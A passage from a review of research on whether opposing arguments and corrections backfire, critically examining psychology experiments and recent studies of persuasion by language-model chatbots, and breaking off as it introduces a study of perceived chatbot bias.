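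To choose between them, Huang and colleagues had 448 online participants read about a fictitious armed bank robbery and a guideline recommending ten years in prison. Participants proposed a sentence, and 87 percent chose between 5 and 15 years. They then read the longest sentence a court had supposedly given for such a crime, followed by a judge's sentence for this robber. Each was randomly set at 15, 30 or 50 years. The researchers used the longest past sentence to widen or narrow participants' perspective, and the judge's sentence as the persuasive message. Participants then proposed a sentence again.

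The average proposed sentence rose from 10.2 to 14.3 years, although the median stayed at 10. Participants' proposals first rose and then fell as the judge's sentence grew longer, which the original model predicts. People who had read about a longer past sentence also proposed longer sentences.

Only 15 of the 448 participants moved away from the judge's sentence. The share was 4.7 percent among those who read the 15-year sentence, 2.0 percent for the 30-year sentence and 3.3 percent for the 50-year sentence. The pullback and independent versions predict the most backfire at 50 years, but there was no sign of this. Even these few cases may be noise, since the experiment had no control group that proposed a sentence twice without reading the judge's.

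The number of people who moved away was more informative than the curve. When Huang and colleagues fitted each formula to the final proposals, weight discounting fit best, but the pullback version fit almost as well, so the comparison barely distinguishes a model that allows backfire from one that rules it out.

Support for ψ = kD/P was also mixed. Participants rated the judge's decision lower on importance, fairness and similar qualities when it was farther from their own view (larger D), and when their perspective was narrower (smaller P). The ratio D/P did not help explain those ratings, but it did help predict the final proposals.

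### An experiment that reported backfire

Zhao and Fink (2021), by contrast, found a backfire effect in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*. In their experiment with 458 participants, a message that agreed with people's existing views persuaded them, while one that opposed those views backfired. They attribute the backfire to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened.

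Pressure can reverse persuasion. In a 1992 experiment by Wright and colleagues, female students received basic information about two men and chose the one they found more attractive. With no message, 56 percent chose candidate A. When a message praised him and told the women they had no choice but to pick him, 14 percent did. The gap between message and listener cannot easily explain this result, because more than half of the women would have chosen him without the message.

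Zhao's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, appears to describe the same experiment as the 2021 article. Students at the University of Maryland said whether they supported or opposed the state's legal age for drinking or for marriage. All except the control groups then read a message for or against the law, with either strong or weak arguments. Half the messages ended with a statement that readers were forced to agree.

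Reactance theory predicts that such an ending will backfire most among people who already agree, because they have a freedom to disagree that they are not using, whereas opponents are already using theirs. The ending made students feel more threatened, but it did not cause backfire among those who agreed with the message. Zhao instead reports backfire among students who read weak arguments against their own side, and among students who held strong beliefs before reading arguments against them.

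Zhao attributed the backfire mainly to counter-arguing, or answering a message's arguments with reasoned objections. Students listed the thoughts they had while reading, and two coders counted the objections. Students raised more objections to weak arguments, and those who raised more objections favoured a legal age farther from the one the message supported. Anger explained little of the effect of weak arguments, although the difference between anger and counter-arguing as mechanisms was not statistically significant.

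The article's and the dissertation's explanations of the cause may differ less than their wording suggests, because researchers commonly measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, which include objections to the message.

The more serious problem is that the students may not have moved away from the message at all. Zhao compared them with a control group that mixed supporters and opponents of the law. On a measure of how much students liked the current drinking age, the control group averaged 19.9. Opponents of the law who read weak arguments for it averaged 13.2, and supporters who read weak arguments against it averaged 33.0. Zhao counts both results as backfire, but even without reading anything, opponents would probably have scored below the control average and supporters above it.

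Other results in the dissertation fit this explanation. Students who read a threatening message supporting their own side also fell above and below the control average, at 38.8 and 12.1, and in their case Zhao interprets the gap as persuasion. Strong arguments against students' own side also seemed to backfire on some measures, most of all among students with strong prior beliefs, who would have started farthest from the average.

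Guess and Coppock avoided this problem by dividing their control group into proponents and opponents as well. Zhao could not, because the control group never said which side it took. Weak and strong arguments can still be compared fairly, because they were assigned at random. On the drinking age, students who read weak arguments against their side ended up farther from the message than those who read strong ones. This shows that weak arguments were less persuasive, but both groups could have moved towards the message. Zhao and Fink's result has the same weakness if it relies on the same control average.

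### Varying distance and dislike

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, ran two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands to test whether people who disagree strongly push each other further apart. Some simulations of polarisation are built on this assumption.

In the first experiment, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. Each then saw another student's opinion on one issue, said how much they would probably like that person and rated the issue again. They repeated this seven to nine times with different people and issues, which produced 617 observations.

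On average, students moved further towards the other person's opinion the more they had disagreed. They moved an estimated 2, 10 and 17 points, respectively, when they started about 20, 50 and 80 points apart. Curved relationships, including one that turned negative at large distances, fit the results no better than a straight line. The few shifts away from the other person occurred mainly when the two already nearly agreed. Random changes in answers could explain much of this, because someone who already holds the same opinion as the other person can only move away from it.

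Noisy answers create false convergence, which could also have made the relationship look steeper than it was, and the researchers had no control group to correct for this. The false convergence might have hidden a small reversal, but it is unlikely to explain movements as large as 17 points.

The second experiment tested whether disliking someone makes people move away from their opinion. In the laboratory, 100 students interacted anonymously with real partners. In some rounds, students learned unflattering things about their partner, for example that the partner had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating) or had chosen to send them an insulting message. They then saw the partner's opinion, and later the two exchanged persuasive messages.

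| Change of opinion by the end of the round | Ordinary rounds | Rounds designed to cause dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the partner | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| None | 38.2% | 36.8% |
| Away from the partner | 7.6% | 9.4% |

The small difference in movement away from the partner could easily have been due to chance. But after students had seen the partner's opinion, the average liking score was still 56.6 in the rounds designed to cause dislike, compared with 60.2 in the others, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Most students did not dislike their partners, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to someone they despise. The evidence on distance is stronger. When the two opinions were very far apart, liking tended to fall below neutral, but students still moved towards their partners on average.

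### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over backfire arises because studies make different comparisons. Huang and colleagues and Takács and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's earlier answer, and found very little movement away from the message. Zhao compared people on one side of an issue with an average of both sides, which can look like backfire even when nobody has moved. The 458-person experiment also grouped messages by which side they took and did not vary their distance from the listener's view in steps. Even a sound finding of backfire from it would therefore not show how large that distance must be before a message backfires.

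The difference between an inverted U and a straight line probably comes more from the messages. A 50-year sentence was five times the guideline, so participants could easily dismiss the judge as unreasonable. The students in Groningen saw opinions that other students actually held, so they had less reason to be suspicious.

People may also need time to counter-argue. In a 1991 experiment, Kaplowitz and Fink found no relationship between a message's distance from people's views and the number of objections they raised, but more distant messages did provoke more objections when people had longer to consider their final positions. Huang and colleagues gave no extra time, and their message was little more than a number. Their result may not apply to a chatbot that argues at length, which gives people more claims to object to and more time to object. The students in Groningen did exchange arguments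 without moving apart, but none of them had to read arguments that researchers had deliberately made weak.

Involvement is another plausible reason. Nobody had a personal stake in the fictitious robber's sentence, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Takács and colleagues sought out committed campaigners like those the Sherifs studied. Takács and colleagues also deliberately kept group identity out of their experiments, and they acknowledge that it might be what makes opinions diverge. Some earlier experiments had found that people moved away from the opinions of a rival group. But in several of those experiments, participants also saw that their own group held more extreme opinions than they did, so they may have been moving towards their own group rather than away from the rival one.

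## How often do opposing facts and arguments backfire?

In most experiments, people who read facts or arguments against their own side move slightly towards the message or don't change their views. Experiments rarely find that people move away from it on average. Many researchers came to think that backfire was common, but two of the best-known experiments behind that view had fewer than 200 participants combined.

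Guess and Coppock trace the idea that arguments can backfire to a 1944 book on a presidential campaign. In it, Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues mentioned in passing "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested what happens when people with opposing views read the same conflicting evidence. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford University students and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, they saw the results first, then the details, criticisms and replies. At both stages, they estimated how far their views had changed on a scale from −8 to +8.

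| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bare results of the study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Bare results of the study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full account of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full account of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both full accounts combined | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Students on both sides moved towards a study's finding when they had read only its results. They reported becoming firmer in their original views only after reading the details and criticisms, perhaps because the criticisms gave them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. Both sides rated the study that suited them as better conducted and more convincing.

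The study's weakness is that the students themselves reported how much their views had changed. Someone who has spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's evidence may feel more certain without holding a different opinion. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation on capital punishment when participants reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared ratings from before and after the reading has found it. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that some people do move from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

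The experiment also lacked a control group, because all 48 students read both studies. Guess and Coppock repeated it with 118 people online and found the same pattern, but larger. Supporters reported moving 2.58 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.06 points away from it. When Guess and Coppock added a comparison with people who read something else, the polarisation disappeared.

### A correction about weapons in Iraq

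*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) included a control group. In 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For students outside the control group, the story also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

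Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read no correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64 percent of those who read one. Among everyone else, 22 percent agreed without the correction and 13 percent agreed with it. This is backfire in the strict sense, but it rests on 33 conservatives, and different answers from a handful of them would have closed the gap. The wording may also have contributed. Someone who thinks Iraq hid its weapons would expect investigators to find nothing, so the correction did not directly contradict the statement.

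When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version of the experiment the following spring, with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. They suggested several reasons, including the new wording and the Bush administration's shift away from weapons as the justification for the war.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, points out that only two of his five experiments with Reifler produced backfire, but that journalists and other researchers often treated the result as a general law. He now considers such effects "extremely rare in practice".

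### Larger experiments

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for more cases of backfire. Across five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 polarised issues of the kind where backfire seemed most likely. Flynn and Li, in a summary also called *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, explain that the false claims came from politicians and the corrections from neutral government data.

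Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that no correction backfired, and that corrections made beliefs more accurate on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. Guess and Coppock instead count one backfire in 36 tests, a rate that chance could easily produce. Partisanship still mattered. The researchers who tested the corrections told the journalism institute Poynter in 2016 that people were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other party.

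Wood and Porter tested beliefs about facts, and people can accept a fact without changing their opinion of a policy. Guess and Coppock's three experiments covered attitudes as well:

- Gun control: 2,122 people from a nationally representative American sample, some of whom read an invented study linking strict gun laws to either fewer or more shootings. The experiment began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida.
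- The minimum wage: 1,169 people recruited online, who watched two videos arguing for an increase, two against, one of each, or two neutral ones.
- The death penalty: 686 people recruited online, who read two reports adapted from the 1979 experiment. Each report found that executions reduced crime, increased it or had no clear effect.

The participant numbers for the last two come from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects small errors in the published article without changing its conclusions. The table gives estimated effects, adjusted for participants' characteristics. "For" means evidence favouring stricter gun laws, a higher wage or the death penalty.

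| Outcome | Evidence for: effect on opponents | Evidence for: effect on supporters | Evidence against: effect on opponents | Evidence against: effect on supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share supporting stricter gun laws | +2 points | +1 point | −3 points | −7 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$1.40 | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Support for the death penalty (7-point scale), per report | +0.074 | +0.015 | −0.040 | −0.326 |

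None of the effects in the table shows backfire, which would appear as a minus sign in the first column of effects or a plus sign in the last. Several are too small to distinguish from zero, though, and the response of death penalty opponents is better described as resistance. They accepted much of the evidence but kept their opinion. Reading two reports in favour instead of two against raised their support by only 0.227 points, compared with 0.682 among supporters, but it raised belief that executions deter crime by about one point in both groups.

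The wage figures use people who saw one video from each side as the baseline. Subtracting the estimates for people who watched neutral videos gives a fairer test, and the effects keep the same direction. The favourable videos raised opponents' preferred wage by about $1.20, and the unfavourable ones lowered supporters' by about $1.21. The death penalty experiment had no group that read nothing, so the same check isn't possible there.

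Across all outcomes, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. The exception, on a combined index of gun attitudes, was tiny and smaller than its standard error. Guess and Coppock also looked separately at Democrats, independents and Republicans, at people with extreme views, and at people grouped by how much they cared about the issue. The only hint of backfire came from people who thought gun control unimportant, which is the opposite of what theories of backfire predict, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

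### Weeks of exposure outside the survey

A single article in a survey exposes people to little disagreement. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that shared posts from the other political side. The account shared 24 messages a day for a month, or roughly 700 in all, according to *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak, 2022).

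Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative than Republicans in the control group. Democrats showed no reliable change. Casas and colleagues put effects in this line of research at around a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small. A clear result among Republicans and an unclear one among Democrats also do not establish that the two groups differ.

Still, this study is the most serious evidence for backfire from opposing views. It had a randomised control group within each party, and it measured people after weeks of exposure in a setting they already used.

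Casas and colleagues tried to create conditions at least as likely to cause backfire. They paid American liberals to read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. They asked participants to read one article every other day for twelve days and write a reaction to each. Browsing records suggest participants took the task seriously, spending an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on an article. At the end, the researchers compared 505 readers with 279 people in a control group.

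Readers' positions on the economy, climate change, immigration, guns and Donald Trump did not become more extreme, even among readers with strong political identities. Readers also did not grow colder towards the other party. They became slightly more hostile towards people who disagreed with them on certain issues, by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations on some measures, but these results were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

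The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With groups the size of the second experiment's, a simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. Casas and colleagues narrowed this by using each person's earlier answers, but they could still have missed an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation. Their readers also chose their own articles and rated the outlets as fairly moderate, so the material may have been milder than the researchers intended.

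Other field experiments that Casas and colleagues review had broadly similar results to theirs. In one, making Fox News or HuffPost people's browser homepage for a month had no polarising effect. In another, Facebook users who subscribed to outlets from the opposing side became less hostile towards it, and their policy views did not change.

### What might explain the exceptions

Noisy measurement probably accounts for some of the reported cases of backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had earlier reviewed 31 studies containing 72 measures, half of which were single questions and half combinations of several. Single questions, which are usually less reliable, produced 81 percent of the backfire effects. The effects that researchers attributed to a threatened worldview had appeared only in subgroups, which varied between studies. The team's own experiments did not support the worldview explanation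 either, since corrections were no more likely to backfire on claims that people thought important or believed strongly.

Noise affects treated and untreated people alike, so it cannot by itself make a correction repeatedly appear to backfire. But it can produce a large difference by chance in a small sample, and surprising results are easier to publish than null results. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* later tried to reproduce one reported backfire, using several questions combined to measure each outcome, and did not find it.

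Some exceptions have held up better. Guess and Coppock mention an experiment in which correcting a myth about vaccines reduced the intention to vaccinate among people already wary of them, a result that Nyhan and Reifler obtained again in 2015. The correction changed what people planned to do, which need not follow from whether they believed the myth. A correction might settle one worry and remind people of others.

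The Twitter result may be due more to identity than to argument. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Caught in a political echo chamber* (2018) that the accounts shared messages from political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that the researchers thought people might have responded better to posts by ordinary people. A Republican who reads hundreds of posts by prominent liberals learns a lot about what the other side stands for, and so about what a Republican is supposed to oppose. Coppock's claim that people respond to information in parallel does not extend to group cues like these. But partisan cues alone cannot be enough to cause backfire, because Breitbart and Mother Jones carry them too.

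Hostile tone may also cause backfire, but this has been poorly tested. The posts came from partisan figures and may often have been scathing, but the experiment could not separate the effect of their tone from the effect of who wrote them. Guess and Coppock used dry summaries and polished videos, and they speculate that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other.

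Repetition alone seems a less likely cause of backfire. Having a partisan homepage for a month did not polarise people on average. Guess and Coppock also discuss an experiment by David Redlawsk and colleagues in which small amounts of unwelcome information had no detectable effect and large amounts moved people in the direction of the information. If repetition matters, it is probably because something else is being repeated, such as a reminder of whose side the speaker is on.

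### When moving apart is reasonable

Even when people's beliefs do diverge, this does not prove that they are reasoning badly. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses, background assumptions and evidence depend on one another, to analyse how two people with opposing beliefs should respond to the same evidence. In some situations both should become more confident in their own beliefs, in others both should become less confident, and in others one should become more confident and the other less.

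People can disagree about whether a source is honest as well as about the question at hand. Suppose a labour ministry announces that the last increase in the minimum wage caused no job losses. An honest ministry would say this 80 percent of the time if no jobs had been lost and 20 percent of the time if some had. A dishonest one would say it 40 percent of the time if no jobs had been lost and 80 percent of the time if some had, because it would then have something to hide. A supporter and an opponent of the increase agree on these percentages but disagree about whether the ministry is honest.

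| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief that no jobs were lost | 70% | 30% |
| Belief that the ministry is honest | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of the announcement if no jobs were lost | 76% | 44% |
| Chance of the announcement if jobs were lost | 26% | 74% |
| Belief that no jobs were lost, after the announcement | 87% | 20% |

The supporter's value in the third row, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Bayes' rule then gives the final row. Both people have applied the rule correctly, and the announcement has backfired with the opponent.

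Ordinary distrust would not have lowered the opponent's belief. If the opponent thought that a dishonest ministry would make the announcement 80 percent of the time whatever the truth, their belief would have risen slightly, from 30 to about 32 percent. A listener moves the other way only if they treat the message as a sign that the opposite is true. Nyhan and Reifler made a similar point about the conservatives in their study, who could have ignored the correction if they had merely distrusted the press.

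In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp simulated many such networks and found that polarisation was fairly common among them. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that an unbiased reading of the evidence could also have produced the 1979 results. Both papers show what is possible, but they do not establish that the Stanford students reasoned this way.

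This defence also has a limit. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict in themselves must be irrational. Someone who knew beforehand that any evidence would strengthen their view should have strengthened it already. In the example, the opponent's belief would have risen to 48 percent if the ministry had made no announcement, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the original 30 percent. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, but has to give up some of the standard assumptions to defend it.

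### What the null results leave open

The large experiments rule out backfire as the usual response to opposing facts and arguments. They also rule out large average reversals on the topics tested, but not smaller ones. Within two standard errors of the estimates, the evidence for gun control could have lowered opponents' support for it by up to 6 percentage points, and the videos favouring a higher minimum wage could have lowered opponents' preferred wage by at most about 6 cents.

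Averages may also hide a minority who moved away from the evidence. To look for one, Guess and Coppock used a statistical model to predict the effect on each participant. It predicted movement towards favourable evidence for 93 percent of them, and the errata give between 97.7 and 99.6 percent in reruns. None of the predicted reversals was distinguishable from zero. But the model could use only recorded characteristics such as age and party, so it would miss people who differed in some other way. In the minimum-wage experiment, opinions were more spread out among people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos than among those who watched neutral ones, though a wider spread is only weak evidence of backfire.

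False beliefs can persist even if corrections don't backfire. Nyhan attributes their persistence to the limited reach of corrections and to their effects fading over time. Of the Americans who read a disputed article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3 percent also read its fact-check. More Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in 2011, but belief had returned to its earlier level by the next year.

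The biggest gap is that nearly everyone in these experiments read or watched something that could not reply. Guess and Coppock accept that people might respond differently when arguing with an opponent, and a chatbot that tailors its replies to each objection is closer to that situation than a news article is.

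## When do AI-written arguments backfire?

AI-written arguments seldom backfire. The best evidence that they can comes from insulting messages about a view the reader cares about deeply. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) had a language model argue against each participant's position on the issue that mattered most to them. Vitriolic arguments made participants more committed to their position on most measures, while civil arguments did not and sometimes softened it.

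### Arguing against people's most important views

In most earlier experiments, researchers chose the topics, and even a topic that dominates the news may matter little to a particular participant. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge argued in 2006 that people become more extreme only when they already hold strong attitudes and the arguments are heated. Velez and Liu tried to create both conditions.

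The researchers asked each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and to state their position in a sentence. The survey software sent the answer to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which turned it into a statement that the participant rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The model then generated arguments about that statement. For example, when one person wrote that Congress should address the cost of healthcare, the model generated the counterargument that some solutions could be unpopular with voters. Participants named 66 different issues, and none accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

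The method did identify strong attitudes. In the second experiment, participants' agreement with their own statement averaged 6.76 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for a less important issue they picked from a list. An argument against their statement was therefore about as far from their position as the scale allowed. About three-quarters of participants had held their view for more than four years.

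| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | 1,782 | Four short arguments against their position, or two on each side | Four short arguments for their position |
| 2 (2022) | 1,137 | The same, a week after a first survey | The same |
| 3 (2022) | 2,000 recruited | A passionate but civil paragraph against their position | An unrelated text |
| 4 (2023) | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph against their position | An unrelated text |
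| 5 (2023) | 1,922 | A hostile or a civil paragraph against their position | An unrelated text |

In the first two experiments, Velez and Liu also told some participants to judge the arguments fairly, and others to consider what the arguments meant to them given their existing beliefs. They expected the second instruction to encourage motivated reasoning. Participants did resist the opposing arguments. In the first experiment, about 25 percent of their comments on opposing arguments were disparaging, compared with 9 percent on supporting ones. But their agreement with their own position differed between the groups by less than 0.03 points on the 7-point scale.

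In the second experiment, people who read only opposing arguments were slightly less certain of their position afterwards than people who read only supporting ones, by 0.13 to 0.17 points on a 9-point scale. Nobody read an unrelated text, so this gap alone can't show which group changed. Velez and Liu therefore compared each person's answers before and after reading, and found that people had become less certain after opposing arguments, not more certain after supporting ones.

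The third experiment used a proper control group and gave the clearest result. A civil paragraph reduced people's agreement with their own position by 0.51 points out of 7 (standard error 0.09). Agreement fell more among politically knowledgeable people, although theories of motivated reasoning predict that they will resist most. The paragraph had no detectable effect on certainty.

Still, none of these experiments could have detected much backfire. In the first, 71 percent of participants rated their certainty at the maximum before reading anything, so no argument could have raised their score.

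### Adding insults

Velez and Liu developed two new measures to leave more room at the top of the scale. "Attitude extremity" is how willing people are to make sacrifices for their position, and "attitude defence" is how willing they are to stand up for it in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. Fewer than 1 percent of participants had the highest score for extremity, and about 13 percent did for defence.

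Velez and Liu also told the model to make its arguments "emotionally charged" and to attack what the person had said. A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. OpenAI's content filters were on, and the researchers found no derogatory terms in the texts, so the messages were probably milder than much of the abuse people see online.

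The table shows the effects in scale points, compared with reading an unrelated text. Positive numbers mean that people became more committed to their original position, and standard errors are in brackets.

| | Attitude extremity | Attitude defence |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, hostile argument | +0.18 (0.06) | +0.19 (0.07) |
| Experiment 5, hostile argument | +0.20 (0.07) | −0.02 (0.09) |
| Experiment 5, civil argument | +0.09 (0.07) | −0.22 (0.09) |

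Hostile arguments increased extremity in both experiments, which is fairly good evidence of backfire. They also increased defence in the first experiment, but there was no sign of that effect in the second.

It is less certain that the hostility caused the backfire. In experiment 5, the hostile argument raised extremity by 0.11 points more than the civil one. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference on defence was larger, at 0.20 points, but there the civil argument softened people's commitment and the hostile one had no effect, so the insults removed the argument's persuasive effect without reversing it.

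The new measures also capture commitment more than position. After being insulted, someone who supports a higher minimum wage might give more money to the campaign without wanting the wage to be any higher. That would still be a bad result for whoever sent the message, but most other experiments measure movement along an opinion scale. Velez and Liu also didn't follow up with people to see whether the increase lasted.

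They suggest that people may match the tone of an argument, so that aggression provokes aggression and entrenches both sides. That explanation doesn't depend on a machine having written the text. Participants only learned that GPT-3 was involved in a debriefing at the end, so the experiments show how people react to hostile text written by AI, but not how they react when they know an AI is insulting them.

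### What newer models add

The models in these experiments are now very old. Experiments 3 to 5 used GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, and each participant read a single paragraph and could not discuss it with the model. A newer model would probably make a better civil case and could answer objections. Insults take little skill, though, so better models may not change their effect as much.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used GPT-4 in a similar experiment with about 3,300 people in the United States and Britain. Participants named their most important issue, gave their reasons and read a counter-argument written as a social media reply. The researchers independently varied whether the reply was respectful, whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and which party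 its author supported, if any.

A disrespectful tone made people less open to other views on the issue and reduced the chance of a high-quality answer by nine percentage points. But neither the tone nor the author's party detectably changed how strongly people held their position or how certain they were of it.

This result conflicts with Velez and Liu's less than it seems to. Every participant read a counter-argument, so the experiment compared tones without testing whether a disrespectful message was worse than none. People answering about their most important issue may also have started near the top of the scale, the problem that led Velez and Liu to develop new measures. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that rudeness reliably hardens opinions.

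Bluntness alone does not seem to cause backfire either. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans, who knew they were talking to an AI. The chatbot used GPT-4o-mini and opposed whichever of four political views the participant held most strongly. One version was firm and never acknowledged the participant's view. Compared with a chat about firefighters, it moved people towards the middle of the scale by 0.28 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44). A courteous version, which acknowledged participants' views and asked questions, moved them about as much and did more to improve their feelings towards people who disagreed with them.

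However, the firm chatbot argued without insulting anyone, and none of these experiments tested how people respond to abuse from a chatbot they know is an AI.

### Do people harden when a chatbot opposes their values?

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that backfire may be common when a chatbot's values conflict with the listener's. In the experiment, 336 Americans rated their support for defence spending from 1 to 8 before and after talking to a chatbot. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one for higher spending, and one stayed neutral.

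Wise and colleagues count backfire in 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts and in 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the one arguing for increases. The people who talked to the neutral chatbot serve as a control group for these figures.

| Group | Chatbot | Wanted higher spending than before | No change | Wanted lower spending than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | For cuts | 12 of 35 (34%) | 15 (43%) | 8 (23%) |
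| Conservatives | Neutral | 9 of 35 (26%) | 20 (57%) | 6 (17%) |
| Liberals | For increases | 23 of 62 (37%) | 32 (52%) | 7 (11%) |
| Liberals | Neutral | 9 of 68 (13%) | 50 (74%) | 9 (13%) |

Among conservatives, 34 percent moved away from the chatbot's position after it argued for cuts, but 26 percent moved in the same direction after a neutral conversation. With only 35 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 21 percentage points, so it is weak evidence of backfire. Slightly more conservatives also moved towards supporting cuts after the chatbot argued for them than after the neutral conversation.

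The figures for liberals show no backfire. The 32 people whom Wise and colleagues count as evidence of backfire did not change their rating, which shows resistance instead. Many of them argued fiercely with the chatbot, and one said that the discussion had "crystalized" their thinking but not changed their choice. Only 7 liberals moved away from the chatbot's position, a slightly smaller share than after a neutral conversation. Nearly three times as many liberals moved towards higher spending as in the neutral group. Some liberals had already chosen the lowest rating and could not go lower, which could hide some backfire, but their unchanged answers are not evidence of it.

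The experiment also did not isolate the effect of threatened values. Both persuasive chatbots were instructed to appeal to fiscal conservatism, the wish to limit government spending and debt. The case for cuts therefore gave conservatives a conclusion that many of them disliked, supported by a value that many of them probably shared. To test whether threatened values cause backfire, researchers would need to present similar listeners with the same conclusion, supported by different values.

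The results exclude 178 of the 514 people recruited, who lost their connection, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. If the people the chatbot annoyed most gave up early, the table would understate backfire.

### Two ways of presenting a fact-check

Müller and Holzinger (2026), in *When Truth Misleads*, report that 39.3 percent of ratings moved away from the truth after a traditional fact-check, compared with 13.6 percent after an alternative version they call "phase-aware coherence analysis". This version describes how a claim fits with the beliefs of several communities, without relying on an institution's verdict. The researchers hope to generate such texts automatically in future.

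These figures come from 45 Austrian students, who rated claims about the health effects of 5G, trees and air quality, and mRNA vaccines on a scale from 0 to 10. In a control group that read neither text, 25.9 percent of ratings also moved away from the truth.

| Group | Ratings | Moved away from the truth | Average movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional fact-check | 56 | 39.3% | −0.39 |
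| Alternative framing | 44 | 13.6% | 0.00 |
| No text | 58 | 25.9% | −0.14 |

Most of the apparent backfire therefore also occurred without a fact-check. The remaining gap of 13 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, which is at least 17 points and larger once we account for each student giving several ratings. The average changes did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .44). The total of 158 ratings is also hard to explain, since 45 students rating three claims each should have produced at most 135.

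The 26-point gap between the two framings is harder to attribute to chance. But ratings varied much more after the traditional fact-check, so it may have moved more people's answers in both directions. That would increase the number who moved the wrong way even if the average stayed the same.

The strongest hint of backfire concerns mRNA vaccines. Ratings moved 1.42 points away from the truth after the traditional fact-check, compared with 0.20 points in the control group. The difference is large, but it is based on 19 ratings in one group and 20 in the other, and it is one of many comparisons in the paper. On 5G, the fact-check moved ratings one point towards the truth.

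The pattern across students doesn't support the proposed explanation either. Müller and Holzinger's model predicts that official corrections will backfire among people who distrust institutions. But after a traditional fact-check, the students who trusted institutions most moved furthest from the truth, while the most distrustful students showed no average change. There were only five students in the most distrustful group across all three conditions. Students who trust science may already have given nearly correct answers, which would leave them little room to move closer to the truth.

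### Distrust reduces persuasion without reversing it

A much larger experiment shows how distrust of a chatbot affects persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT, which was told not to make up evidence, tried to change their minds. It used GPT-4.1, a much newer model than those in Velez and Liu's experiments.

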